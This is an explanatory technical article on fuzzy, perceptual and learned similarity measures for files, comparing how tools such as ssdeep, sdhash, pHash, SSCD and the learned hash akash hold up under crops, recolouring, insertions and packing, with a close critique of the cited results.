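# Whether learned similarity measures for files stay reliable under cropping, recolouring, geometric change and compression

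## Files, similarity measures and kinds of edit

A similarity measure for files takes two files and returns a number for how likely it is that one is a version of the other. Forensic examiners use such measures to find altered copies of known files on a seized disk. Malware analysts use them to group new programs with older relatives, and people who run photo platforms or build datasets use them to find reposted and duplicate pictures. Engineers long wrote the comparison rules by hand. In a learned similarity measure, a model learns to compare files from examples, usually pairs made by editing an original. An edit here means any change that produces another version of a file, from one flipped bit to recompression. The practical question is whether the model still matches a file after an edit that was rare or absent in its training.

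### One photograph, four versions

A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, stored as an uncompressed bitmap with three bytes per pixel, takes up about 36 million bytes. Someone could make four versions of it. The first has a single flipped bit, which makes one pixel slightly lighter. The second is a JPEG that looks identical but takes up a fraction of the space. The third is cropped to the middle half of its width and height, and the fourth has a sepia filter over the whole picture. Most people would call all four the same photograph.

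A cryptographic hash such as MD5 or SHA-256 turns all the bytes of a file into a short code. Changing one bit produces a completely different code, so none of the four versions has the same code as the original. *Approximate Matching*, an overview by the US standards institute NIST, explains that exact hashes show whether two files are identical but cannot distinguish a pair that differs by one bit from a pair with nothing in common.

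A fuzzy hash also works on the bytes, but a small change in the input should change its digest little or not at all (Raff and Nicholas, 2017). A digest is the short code or vector that a measure computes from a file and compares with others. The flipped bit no longer prevents a match. The JPEG still fails to match because its bytes are unrelated to those of the bitmap. The sepia version also fails, although it has the same length and layout as the original, because nearly every byte has a new value. Whether the cropped version matches depends on the tool.

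A perceptual hash is computed from the decoded pixels or sound by fixed rules. A flipped bit or JPEG compression hardly changes it. A sepia filter also has little effect, because most of these hashes discard colour first. Cropping usually prevents a match.

A learned descriptor is a digest that a trained model produces. A model that takes pixels as input can match all four versions if its training included crops and colour changes. A model that takes bytes as input works from the same bytes as the fuzzy hash. One example is the learned file hash in *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding* (Azarafrooz and Brock, 2019), which was trained on programs with bits overwritten in place.

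### From file to decision

All these tools except the cryptographic hash follow the same steps. The software first extracts features, the small units that it will compare. Harichandran, Breitinger and Baggili (2016), in *Bytewise Approximate Matching*, distinguish three levels at which software can extract features: the raw bytes, the bytes plus some knowledge of the file format, and the content as a person would perceive it. The software then condenses the features into a digest, and a comparison function computes a score from two digests.

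Similarity scores come on different scales and mean different things. Some tools count differences, so zero is a perfect match, and others count agreement. Roussev (2011), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Similarity Hashes*, warns against reading a score of 40 out of 100 as a 40% overlap. The score is closer to a level of confidence that the two files share something substantial.

Similarity measures can also differ in whether they compute resemblance or containment. If A and B are the feature sets of two files, resemblance is |A∩B| / |A∪B|, the shared features as a fraction of all features in either file. Containment is |A∩B| / |A|, the fraction of A's features that also occur in B. If a fragment has 100 features and all of them occur in a file with 1,000 features, its resemblance to the file is 0.1 and its containment is 1. A tool that measures resemblance can therefore score an exact excerpt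 as a poor match.

Finally, the operator compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to declare a match. Thresholds vary with the tool and the purpose. The original version of the fuzzy hash ssdeep reports any score above zero as a match, whereas Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, required a score of 0.75 out of 1 from a learned descriptor when removing duplicates from a collection of web images.

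### Digests from bytes

A simple way to make a hash tolerate small changes is to cut the file into blocks of, say, 512 bytes and hash each one separately. Flipping one bit then changes only one block's hash, but inserting a byte at the start of the file shifts everything after it by one byte, so no block matches.

ssdeep, which Kornblum (2006), in *Identifying almost identical files using context triggered piecewise hashing*, adapted from a spam filter, avoids this by cutting at places that depend on the content. A rolling hash, a number computed from the last few bytes only, moves along the file byte by byte. Whenever this number leaves a remainder of b − 1 on division by a chosen block size b, ssdeep ends the current piece, hashes it, keeps six bits of the result and writes them as one character. The string of characters is the digest. The cutting points move along with the bytes around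 them, so an insertion disturbs only the pieces nearby, and changing one byte alters at most two characters. To compare two files, ssdeep counts the insertions, deletions, changes and swaps that would turn one string into the other, gives each kind its own weight, and rescales the total to a score from 0 to 100.

The block size grows with the file, to keep the digest to about 64 characters. For the bitmap above, each piece covers several hundred thousand bytes. ssdeep computes one string for block size b and another for 2b, and it can compare two files only if they have a block size in common. The cropped bitmap is a quarter as long, so its block sizes are b/4 and b/2, and ssdeep cannot compare it with the original. Even equal block sizes would hardly help, because the crop cuts each row from 12,000 bytes to 6,000, far too short to hold a typical piece.

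Roussev's own tool, sdhash, takes samples from the file instead. From each neighbourhood it picks the 64-byte sequences that are least likely to occur by chance, hashes them and enters them in a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits that records which items belong to a set, with occasional false positives. Each filter holds 128 sequences, and sdhash starts a new one when it is full. To compare two digests, sdhash finds the best match in the second for each filter in the first, then averages the results. A digest is 2 to 3% of the file's length, or roughly a megabyte for the bitmap. A row of 6,000 unchanged bytes contains many intact 64-byte sequences, so sdhash has a fair chance of matching the cropped bitmap to the original. It would have no chance if both versions were JPEGs, because saving the crop would rewrite the bytes.

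Roussev measured this difference on random data. In each run, two 256 KB files shared half their content, split into eight pieces at random positions. ssdeep returned a positive score in 4% of runs and sdhash in all of them. Random bytes have none of the headers and repeated structures that cause false matches in real files, so the result is better evidence of how the two mechanisms handle scattered overlap than of which tool an examiner should prefer.

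*TLSH* (Oliver, Cheng and Chen, 2013) counts byte patterns instead of matching pieces of files. A five-byte window slides along the file, and at each position the program takes six three-byte combinations from the window and assigns each to one of 128 buckets. It then ranks the buckets by count and uses two bits per bucket to record which quarter of the ranking each belongs to, for a total of 32 bytes. According to the TLSH documentation, a three-byte header brings the digest to 35 bytes, whatever the length of the file. Harichandran and colleagues describe this header as depending on the file's length, a checksum and the spread of the counts. The distance between two files is the sum of the differences between their headers and between their bucket records. Because the counts don't include positions, moving a section from one end of a file to the other barely changes them. However, two unrelated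 files with similar byte statistics can end up close together.

### Digests from decoded content

The classic perceptual hash for pictures is pHash. It shrinks the image to a small grey square and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the square as a sum of wave patterns. The patterns range from broad gradients to fine stripes, and each has a coefficient that gives its strength. pHash keeps the coefficients of 64 of the coarsest patterns and writes a 1 for each coefficient above their median and a 0 for each below. The distance between two pictures, called the Hamming distance, is the number of bits in which their codes differ. PDQ, a hash from Meta, works in much the same way but keeps 256 bits, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), a benchmark of 35 such methods for images, audio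 and video.

Uniform brightening does almost nothing to a pHash until pixels start to reach pure white. Multiplying every pixel by the same constant scales all the coefficients and their median by that constant, so every bit stays the same. Adding a constant to every pixel changes only the coefficient for average brightness. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, which pHash has already dropped. But cropping shifts and enlarges the content relative to the waves, which changes the coefficients in ways that are hard to predict.

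Aubin and colleagues relied on pHash only for copies that differ in compression or scale. They found it unreliable for flips, crops and colour shifts, because the distances for such pairs overlapped with those for unrelated pictures and no threshold could separate them. Judging by the algebra, though, a colour shift should hurt pHash only to the extent that it changes which parts of the picture are lighter than others. Turning a pale yellow coat navy blue changes this pattern, while a sepia filter mostly preserves it.

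For cases that pHash could not handle they turned to SSCD, a learned descriptor of 512 numbers. SSCD comes from contrastive training, which works in rounds. The software draws a batch of photographs and makes two randomly edited copies of each, and the network turns every copy into a vector. Take one copy, and let s₊ be the similarity of its vector to that of its sibling, the other copy of the same photograph. Let sⱼ run over its similarities to all the other copies in the batch, the sibling included. A common form of the loss is

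L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how much the closest competitors weigh. The loss is near zero when the sibling is much closer than everything else, and large when some other photograph is as close. After each batch the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce it. Siblings differ only by their edits, so the network reduces the loss by ignoring those edits while keeping whatever distinguishes one photograph from another. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, SSCD combines this with heavy editing of the training images and an extra term, entropy regularisation, whose purpose is to spread the vectors of different images apart.

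The designer chooses what the descriptor will ignore by choosing the edits used in training. If the list omits rotation, the loss does not reward tolerance of it. The network may still tolerate some rotation, because of its architecture or because a listed edit happens to look similar, but only testing can show whether it does. Adding edits to the list can also remove useful distinctions. For example, a network that has learned to ignore mirror flips will tend to confuse a photograph of a left glove with one of the matching right glove.

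### Two kinds of error and the size of the registry

A measure can miss an edited copy, or it can match a file to an unrelated one. The usual figure for misses is the detection rate, the share of edited files that the measure matches to their true original at a stated threshold. Many papers instead report Recall@1, the share of edited files whose true original ranks first. Recall@1 uses no threshold, and some file always ranks first, even when the query has no original in the registry. A measure with a high Recall@1 can therefore still produce any number of false matches.

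Measuring false matches takes two rates. The pair-level false-match rate, p, is the share of comparisons between unrelated files that pass the threshold. The query-level false-match rate is the share of unregistered files that match at least one registered file. The query-level rate rises with the number of registered files, N, because each query is compared with all of them. The expected number of false matches per query is Np. With ten million files and a p of one in a thousand, which would look excellent in a test on balanced pairs, an average query returns 10,000 wrong files. To keep the expected number at 0.01, p has to be about one in a billion.

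Np is the average number of false matches per query. The chance that a query gets at least one false match cannot exceed Np, and Kazempourradi and colleagues note that this holds even when the comparisons depend on one another. The chance can be much lower, because false matches tend to cluster. For example, one plain product photograph on a white background may match fifty others, while most queries match nothing. A tester therefore has to measure the query-level rate and cannot calculate it from p alone.

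Rates this low are also hard to measure. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their thresholds by comparing 27,684 unregistered queries with 98,985 registered images, which gives about 2.7 billion comparisons. They reported a rate only if it implied at least five false matches in that data, and the lowest that qualified was one in a hundred million. One in a billion would imply fewer than three. Even this benchmark is therefore too small to establish the rate needed for a registry of ten million files.

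Removing duplicates from a collection is harder still, because every file must be compared with every other. Ten million files form about 50 trillion pairs, so even a false-match probability p of one in a billion per pair produces about 50,000 false matches. How much that matters depends on the number of true duplicates. Aubin and colleagues adopted the 0.75 threshold, which had given 90% precision on a standard test set (nine in ten declared matches were right). Precision falls when true copies are scarcer, so they checked pairs from their own collection by eye, in score bands 0.05 wide, before relying on the threshold.

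### Families of edits

An edit family is a group of edits that work the same way, such as crops or codec compression, and severity is the strength of an edit within its family. Severity needs a stated unit, such as side length or area, because a "50% crop" that keeps half of each side keeps only a quarter of the picture.

The table lists the main families of edits, many of them from the 79 image, audio and video edits in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues. Its entries for media files are for the usual compressed formats. Byte order counts as changed when the edited file no longer contains long runs of consecutive bytes from the original. Decoded content means what a screen displays, a loudspeaker plays, a processor executes or a person reads.

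| File type | Edit family | Length changes? | Byte order changes? | Decoded content changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Bit substitution | No | No | From one spot to much of the picture |
| Image | Recompression or new format | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Image | Crop | Yes | Yes | Part disappears, the rest moves |
| Image | Recolouring | Usually | Yes | Colour and brightness, not shapes |
| Image | Rotation, flip, resizing | Usually | Yes | Positions, not colours |
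| Image | Caption, emoji or other overlay | Usually | Yes | Part is hidden |
| Audio | Recompression | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Audio | Excerpt | Yes | Only if the tool re-encodes | Part disappears |
| Audio | Noise, filtering, reverberation | Usually | Yes | Sound quality, not timing |
| Audio | New pitch or tempo | Usually | Yes | Frequencies or timing |
| Video | Recompression | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
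| Video | Crop, rotation, added borders | Usually | Yes | Every frame |
| Video | Excerpt, new speed or frame rate | Yes | Usually | Timing, or part disappears |
| Executable | Bit substitution in non-essential bytes | No | No | Behaviour stays the same |
| Executable | Insertion or deletion | Yes | Later bytes shift, long runs survive | Little, if the program still runs |
| Executable | Recompilation | Usually | Mostly | Instructions, not purpose |
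| Executable | Packing | Yes | Yes | Little, once the program has unpacked itself |
| Document | Revision of the text | Usually | Only in compressed formats | In part |
| Document | Conversion, such as Word to PDF | Yes | Yes | Layout more than wording |

Bit substitution in an executable is the mildest edit in the table, with "no" or its equivalent in every column. Most other edits have a "yes" under byte order, and these make a digest computed from bytes less reliable.

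Results for one file type don't always apply to another, though some of the parallels in this table help. A crop resembles a file fragment, since both keep a part and drop the rest. But a fragment of a program keeps its bytes unchanged, so a tool like sdhash can find it. A cropped JPEG usually keeps none of its old bytes, and its content has also moved within the frame, so only a measure that works on pixels and tolerates the move will find it.

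Recompression and packing form another such pair. Packing means compressing or encrypting a program's contents and adding code that restores them when it runs. Both edits rewrite nearly every byte but leave the content more or less intact. Any image viewer can decode a recompressed JPEG, but the restoring code of a packed program may be unique to it, and an analyst may have to run the program to recover its contents. Even then, comparison is not straightforward because, as Roussev notes, a program's layout in memory differs from its layout on disk. A descriptor's success with recompressed photographs is therefore little reason to expect a similar model to work on packed malware.

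### Which versions count as the same item

These error rates, and any claim that a measure is reliable, depend on which versions count as the same item. Harichandran and colleagues name the lack of a standard definition of similarity as a major obstacle in their field. For example, the strings "ababa" and "cdcdc" are alike if judged by their alternating pattern but not by their letters. Under one working rule they describe, two files are similar when their longest common stretch of bytes reaches, for example, 1% of the total length. By this rule the bitmap and its JPEG copy are unrelated, while two short letters on the same letterhead may well count as versions of each other.

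People who work with pictures define duplicates differently. Aubin and colleagues counted crops, flips, colour shifts and added watermarks as duplicates, but kept different frames from the same series as separate images. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted a second photograph of the same product as a different item, or hard negative, and then had to set aside a few that turned out to be recoloured copies of the registered photograph.

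Whether two files should match can also depend on the purpose of the comparison. Harichandran and colleagues mention an SSH server, a program for remote login, with a backdoor added. Its bytes are almost the same as the clean program's. An analyst tracing versions of the software wants the two to match, but an examiner who skips files that match a list of known-good files would miss the backdoor.

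## A learned file hash trained on bit substitutions

Azarafrooz and Brock, who worked at the security company Cylance, built their learned file hash to help malware analysts trace versions of a program. They cite a count of 121.6 million new malware samples for 2017. Most of these are lightly altered copies of older malware, so an analyst can often learn what a new file does by finding its closest known relative. Fuzzy hashes such as ssdeep already support this search, but they apply the same rules to every collection of files. Azarafrooz and Brock designed their hash, akash (short for adversarial kernel hash), to learn its rules from the files.

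For training, they collected 80,000 malicious programs in Windows' Portable Executable format and made an edited copy of each by overwriting a random number of bits, between 1 and 500. The bits were overwritten in place, so the copy kept its length. The software that picked the positions avoided every bit the program needs, so the copy also behaved the same way.

Azarafrooz and Brock trained the hash only on bit substitutions for two reasons. They could guarantee that a program would still run after a few harmless bits were overwritten, whereas tools that insert or delete parts of an executable sometimes break it. They also wanted to find out whether a hash trained this way would cope with insertions and deletions.

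### From a program to 512 counts

akash does not work on the bytes in their order. It reduces each file f to a list of 512 numbers:

x = hist(f) | hist(f >> 4)

Here hist counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, f >> 4 is the file with all its bits rotated four places to the right, and the vertical bar joins the two histograms. For example, rotation turns the three-byte file 4D 5A 90 (in hexadecimal) into 04 D5 A9, in which each byte combines half of one original byte with half of its neighbour. The second histogram therefore holds a little information about which bytes are next to each other, but all other information about order is lost.

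Flipping one bit changes one byte in each version of the file, so one count in each histogram falls by one and another rises by one. Even 500 flips barely change the histograms of a program with several hundred thousand bytes.

The two histograms come from an older, hand-designed fuzzy hash called sahash. It saves space by storing only the remainder of each count after division by

m = 2^max(8, ⌈log₂(l)/2⌉)

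where l is the length of the file. For a file of 2²⁰ bytes, about a megabyte, m is 1,024, and sahash stores a count of 5,000 as 904. From the differences between two files' remainders it derives a lower bound on their edit distance, the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that would turn one into the other. Because m depends on the length, sahash is unsuited to files of different sizes. Remainders also jump abruptly as counts grow, which rules out the gradual adjustments that train a neural network. akash replaces the remainders with a learned function of the same counts, which makes sahash the nearest thing in the experiment to an unlearned version of akash.

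### Two networks that swap roles

The learned function is a pair of small neural networks, and the distance between their outputs follows a statistical measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares two groups of data, X and X′. Choose a function ψ from some permitted set, average it over each group, and subtract one average from the other. MMD is the largest difference that any permitted function can produce:

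δ = sup over ψ of ( E[ψ(X)] − E[ψ(X′)] )

where E stands for the average and sup for the largest attainable value. If edited programs contained more zero bytes than the originals, a function that responds to zero bytes would bring out the difference. If no permitted function can tell the groups apart, δ is zero. The standard definition also limits the size of ψ. Azarafrooz and Brock leave this limit out of their formula, but without it doubling ψ would double the difference and there would be no largest value.

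Nobody has to search through all these functions. With a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that scores how alike two inputs are, each group can be represented by the average of its kernel functions, called its mean embedding. The largest difference then equals the distance between the two mean embeddings. akash approximates the kernel with s random features:

r(x) = (1/s) · [exp(−x·w₁), …, exp(−x·wₛ)]

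Each w is a list of 512 random weights, and x·w is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by its weight. The features form the first layer of each network. A second layer combines them using trained weights, and its 512 outputs are the digest.

Anyone who wants to rebuild akash has to work out which features it uses, because the paper is ambiguous. The formula has a real exponential, as in Laplace features, but according to the appendix, Fourier features, which use sines and cosines, worked much better, and the Laplace versions produced too many false matches to be practical. The final model probably used Fourier features, in which case the formula is missing an imaginary unit.

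One of the two networks, G, acts as the generator and the other, D, as its adversary. The generator's goal is

min over θ of δ( G(x), D(x′) )

where θ stands for G's adjustable weights, x for the counts of the original and x′ for those of its edited partner. Each training step has two rounds. In the first, G receives the original and D the edited partner. G's weights change to bring the two digests closer together, while D, as the adversary, works against this. In the second round the inputs change places and so do the roles: the network with the edited file is always the adversary. The swapping is meant to make the score symmetrical, so that δ(G(x), D(x′)) equals δ(G(x′), D(x)) and it makes no difference which file the analyst enters first. Training ran for 5,000 passes through the data in batches of 1,000 files, and Azarafrooz and Brock found the results sensitive to the batch size.

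This objective covers only matching pairs and, unlike the contrastive loss behind SSCD, has no term for unrelated files. Two networks that gave every file the same digest would bring δ to zero. The adversary may prevent this, although it is rewarded for a difference between a program and its own edited copy. Only a test can therefore show whether akash distinguishes unrelated programs.

### The results

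Azarafrooz and Brock compared akash with sahash, ssdeep and sdhash. They made one set of test files by bit substitution, as in training. They made the others with LIEF, an open-source library that takes executables apart and rebuilds them. They inserted a section, an imported library or some data after the end of the program, and deleted the digital signature or the debugging information. They compressed files by using LIEF to run UPX, a common packer.

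| Test (figures in %) | akash | ssdeep | sahash | sdhash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit substitutions: detection rate | 97.9 | 86.3 | 31 | 93.4 |
| Insertions and deletions together: detection rate | 85 | 96.3 | 28 | 90.1 |
| Insertions only: detection rate | 88 | 96 | 42 | 93.4 |
| Deletions only: detection rate | 75 | 99 | 36 | 77 |
| UPX compression: detection rate | 0 | 20 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Unrelated pairs correctly left unmatched | 100 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 100 |

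Azarafrooz and Brock's tables confusingly label the detection rates "true negative ratio" and the bottom row "true positive ratio". Normally a positive is a declared match, and a true negative is an unrelated pair that the tool leaves unmatched. Their labels make sense only if "positive" means "different". The text supports this reading, because they describe the 0% for UPX as zero detections and the 100% for unrelated pairs as perfect performance.

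On bit substitutions, akash missed 2.1% of the edited files, compared with 6.6% for sdhash and 13.7% for ssdeep. Azarafrooz and Brock give no confidence intervals, but they mention a test set of 10,000 benign and malicious files. If each figure is based on that many, its sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. Akash's lead is too large to come from luck in the choice of files, though a second training run might have given a somewhat different model. They also report that the distance stays low and smooth for far more than 500 substitutions. Smoothness is weak evidence, since a measure that returned zero for every pair would also have a smooth curve.

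When the edits were insertions and deletions, akash's miss rate rose sevenfold to 15%, and it fell behind both ssdeep and sdhash. These edits were not inherently harder. ssdeep missed only 3.7% of them, a much lower rate than for bit substitutions, because its cutting points move with the content. On packed files, akash came last, detecting none. Packing makes the counts of all byte values nearly equal, which removes most of the information in the histograms.

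### Doubts about individual figures

sahash's overall result for insertions and deletions is 28%, lower than its results for insertions alone (42%) and deletions alone (36%). A mixture of the two should fall somewhere in between. The figures for the other three tools all fit a mixture of about four insertions to one deletion, so this is probably an error in the sahash column. It is also unclear how sahash could detect any insertions when Azarafrooz and Brock describe it as unable to compare files of different sizes.

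The ssdeep result for bit substitutions is also odd. Citing earlier work, Azarafrooz and Brock state that ssdeep always scores zero once more than 70 bytes have changed. If the number of flips in each test file was drawn uniformly from 1 to 500 and each flip fell in a different byte, about 86% of the files had more than 70 changed bytes, and ssdeep should have missed them. The table instead lists a detection rate of 86.3%, which may be a miss rate entered in the wrong column. The figure could also be correct, because bits that a program doesn't need tend to lie together, for example in the padding between sections, and many flips in one place would disturb only a few of ssdeep's pieces. The 70-byte rule would then not hold for this kind of edit.

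The paper does not give the number of UPX test files. The results would fit a sample of only 35, since 20% is 7 out of 35 and 14.2% could be 5 out of 35 (14.28%) with the last digit dropped. If there were only 35 files, a method with a true detection rate of up to 8% could still detect none of them. That would hardly change the verdict on akash, but the ranking of the other three would be unreliable.

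### Thresholds and false matches

To test for false matches, Azarafrooz and Brock took 10,000 malicious programs and drew 10,000 pairs at random from the about 50 million possible. akash and sdhash matched none of these pairs, while ssdeep and sahash each matched 1.7%. A similar test on benign programs gave consistent results.

Zero false matches in 10,000 pairs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 pairs, at 95% confidence. In a registry of 80,000 files, the size of akash's training collection, that rate would produce an average of 24 false matches per query. The test rules out the worry that the training objective would produce a hash that gives every program the same digest, but it cannot show that akash would be usable in a large malware database.

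Some of the 170 "false" matches may also have been correct. Most new malware derives from older malware, so two malicious programs picked at random can easily be related, but the test still counts a match between them as an error.

Azarafrooz and Brock required a score of at least 50 for ssdeep, used the recommended threshold of 21 for sdhash, and kept the designers' settings for sahash. They set akash's threshold at a value that gave zero false positives. If they chose it on the same pairs that they later reported, the perfect score in the bottom row of the table results from that choice and is not evidence of how akash would perform on new files.

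akash's decision also has a hand-designed part. Besides a small learned distance, a match requires sufficient agreement on "uneva", a measure taken from sahash of how irregularly each byte value is spread through the file. The threshold for akash was 80 and that for sahash 97, apparently both for uneva, so akash had the easier condition to meet. The gap between 97.9% and 31% on bit substitutions therefore can't be credited to learning alone.

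sdhash is the fairest rival, because neither it nor akash had any false matches. Against sdhash, akash is 4.5 points ahead on bit substitutions, 5.1 behind on insertions and deletions, and 14.2 behind on UPX. Azarafrooz and Brock object that sdhash's digests grow with the file while akash's have a fixed length. ssdeep's digests are also short, and it has the best result for insertions and deletions, although its false matches may have helped.

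### Does akash generalise?

Azarafrooz and Brock conclude that akash "generalizes well" to insertions and deletions. The 85% detection rate supports this, since it is high for edits that never occurred in training, but it is not clear that training produced this tolerance. Adding a small section to a large program changes its byte counts only slightly, so an untrained distance between the same histograms might do nearly as well. The experiment doesn't test this. It also doesn't include a version of akash trained on insertions and deletions, which would show how much that training improves detection.

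The learned hash akash outperformed the hand-designed tools only on the edit it was trained on. An analyst who doesn't know how a malware author will alter a file would have done better with sdhash, or with ssdeep if a few more false matches were acceptable.

The UPX result did not surprise Azarafrooz and Brock, who note that compression changes a file's structure much more than the other edits do. They measured a detection rate of zero, and their conclusion lists generalisation to compression as future work. They also suspect that the method would suit images and audio, and suggest altering a collection of images by cropping, colour changes and geometric transformations, then measuring how similar the altered images are to the originals. Training and testing a model on the same crops would show whether the method can learn crops, but the suggested experiment would not show whether it tolerates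 edits absent from training.

Even for executables, the evidence is limited. The only packer tested was UPX, which is simple to reverse. All the files were Windows programs, and the training files were all malicious. Azarafrooz and Brock do not describe how they kept relatives of the training programs out of the test set. Near-copies are common in this field, and any that reached the test set could have raised the scores.

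### Image classifiers and unfamiliar distortions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran a more complete experiment of this kind with image classifiers in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). Their networks sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They trained one network from scratch on each of several distortions, including greyscale conversion, low contrast, blurring, rotation and two kinds of noise, then tested every network on every distortion.

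Each network did better than human observers on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel's brightness, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on one performed close to chance on the other.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on all the distortions except one, leaving out uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks reached high accuracy on the eight distortions they were trained on, but only 11 to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise alone scored over 70%, which shows that this type of network can learn to handle the noise and that the other two failed because they hadn't been trained on it.

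In further training runs with uniform noise plus one other distortion, accuracy also rose on a few distortions left out of the training. But these runs lasted twice as long, and Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the longer training explains most of the gain.

Classifying photographs differs from recognising copies because a classifier can discard the details that distinguish one dog from another, while a copy detector needs them. Heavy noise is also rarer in reposted pictures than crops and filters. The percentages therefore don't carry over to learned descriptors, but the experimental design does. Researchers can train a descriptor on all edits but one, then compare it with a descriptor specialised in the omitted edit.

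Three years later, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked why some training edits help with unfamiliar distortions and others don't. Researchers had improved their scores on the ImageNet-C benchmark by editing the training images, while deliberately leaving out the benchmark's own distortions. Mintun and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining edits closely resembled those distortions. In a small experiment, they trained networks without motion blur and found that geometric edits improved the results on motion-blurred images, while colour edits did not. The geometric edits helped because the training procedure sometimes blended several shifted copies of one picture, which looks like blur.

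To measure such resemblance they passed images through a trained classifier and recorded how much an edit t changed its internal response f̂, on average over many images x:

f(t) = E[ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

They then defined the distance between a training recipe and a test distortion c as the distance from the average distorted response to the nearest of many edits a that the recipe can produce:

d = min over a of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

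In an earlier experiment with training on a mixture of two distortions, the error on one of them stayed low until its share of the training images had fallen almost to zero. Because a few similar examples are enough to keep the error low, the comparison uses the nearest edit in the training recipe. An average over the whole recipe would understate its value.

Mintun and colleagues trained a network on small photographs for each of the 512 possible combinations of five geometric and four colour edits. For 12 of the 15 test distortions, the distance predicted the error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would mean that distance and error ranked the combinations in the same order). It did not predict the error well for others, including changes in brightness.

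A new benchmark uses the ten distortions, out of 30 candidates, that least resemble those in ImageNet-C, with their strength adjusted so that an ordinary network makes about as many errors as it does on ImageNet-C. The table gives the error rates for that network and for four published training recipes.

| Training recipe | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on dissimilar distortions (%) | Advantage over ordinary training, before and after (points) |
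|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 → 9.4 |

All the recipes lost some of their advantage. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost nearly all of it, while the two broadest recipes in the table kept more than half. Robust models that did not depend mainly on edited training images showed no consistent decline, so it is unlikely that the new distortions were simply harder.

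These results are more encouraging than those of Geirhos and colleagues because they show that training carries over to similar edits and that broad recipes retain much of their benefit. They also help explain the failure with the two kinds of noise. Mintun and colleagues compared edits by the responses they produced in a network, and found that glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, was more like noise than like other blurs. Edits that look alike to a person can produce very different responses in a network, so a tester who groups edits by eye may overestimate how far training carries over.

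### Copy detectors tested on withheld edits

The closest counterpart for copy detection is a test by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *AnyPattern*. They assembled 100 types of edit, used 90 for training and withheld ten. Producing a training set of ten million images from 100,000 originals took about a million hours of processor time. The test had 25,000 query images, of which 5,000 were copies made with combinations of the withheld edits and 20,000 had no original in the registry.

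Their main measure, μAP, ranks all comparisons together by score and averages the precision down the list. Unlike Recall@1, it is high only if a single threshold suits all queries.

Five detectors trained in the usual way, on a smaller set of edits, reached a μAP of only 14 to 16% on the withheld edits. Four of these, already published, had scored about 60 points higher on DISC21, a standard benchmark that shares many edits with their training. Training the same five designs on the full set of 90 edits raised their μAP to 40–43%. The withheld edits were still new to them, so the gain came solely from the wider range of training edits, in line with what Mintun and colleagues had found.

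Breadth did not close the gap, though. The next table shows several attempts to close it for one detector, Wang and colleagues' baseline.

| Training (μAP in %) | The 90 familiar edits | The ten withheld edits |
|---|---|---|
| 90 edits only | 79.4 | 42.8 |
| The same, with an example of a similar edit supplied at search time | 83.6 | 56.7 |
| Further training on 2,400 images with the new edits | 73.4 | 41.2 |
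| Further training on 20,000 such images | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| Further training on 200,000 such images | 20.1 | 67.5 |

The bottom row helps to check whether the ten withheld edits are harder than the other 90, as the specialist networks of Geirhos and colleagues did for their distortions. With enough training on these edits, the detector reached 67.5%. Lack of training therefore accounts for about 25 of the 37 points between 79.4% and 42.8%, and the difficulty of the edits accounts for at most 12.

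That row also shows that specialising the detector removed most of its ability to recognise copies made with the old edits. An operator who retrains a detector to catch a new kind of edit has to test it on the old ones again.

Wang and colleagues prefer to supply an example at search time. Their system stores pairs of images that demonstrate new edits, picks the pair whose edits look most like those in the query, and feeds it to the network with the query. This needs no further training and improves the results in both columns. They argue that it outperforms retraining, but retraining on 20,000 images gave a better result on the new edits, although it lowered the result on the old ones by six points. Someone must also have noticed the new edit and collected examples of it. Supplying an example improved results only when the network had been trained on the 90 edits, not on the smaller set.

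The backbone of such a detector has usually been pretrained on other images, and that pretraining may have included a "withheld" edit. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without pretraining, the baseline's μAP on the withheld edits fell only from 42.8% to 40.5%, so earlier exposure can explain little of its result. Few researchers report such exposure. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026), a study of watermark detection, is an exception. It marks for every edit whether its family occurred in the pretraining of the underlying network and in the later fine-tuning. The study's detection rates are for a nominal false-positive rate of 20%, far too lenient for searching a registry, but labelling edits this way would suit any test of a learned descriptor.

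A newer detector, described in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), has since been tested on AnyPattern. Lu, Nie and colleagues track where each pixel goes during an edit and use this record to train the network to match the corresponding patches. Their training edits included crops, flips, perspective and colour changes, erased areas and overlaid emoji, but none of the ten withheld edits. The smaller network reached a μAP of 27.1% and the larger 31.7%, about twice the 16.2% of the best earlier detector trained on a small set.

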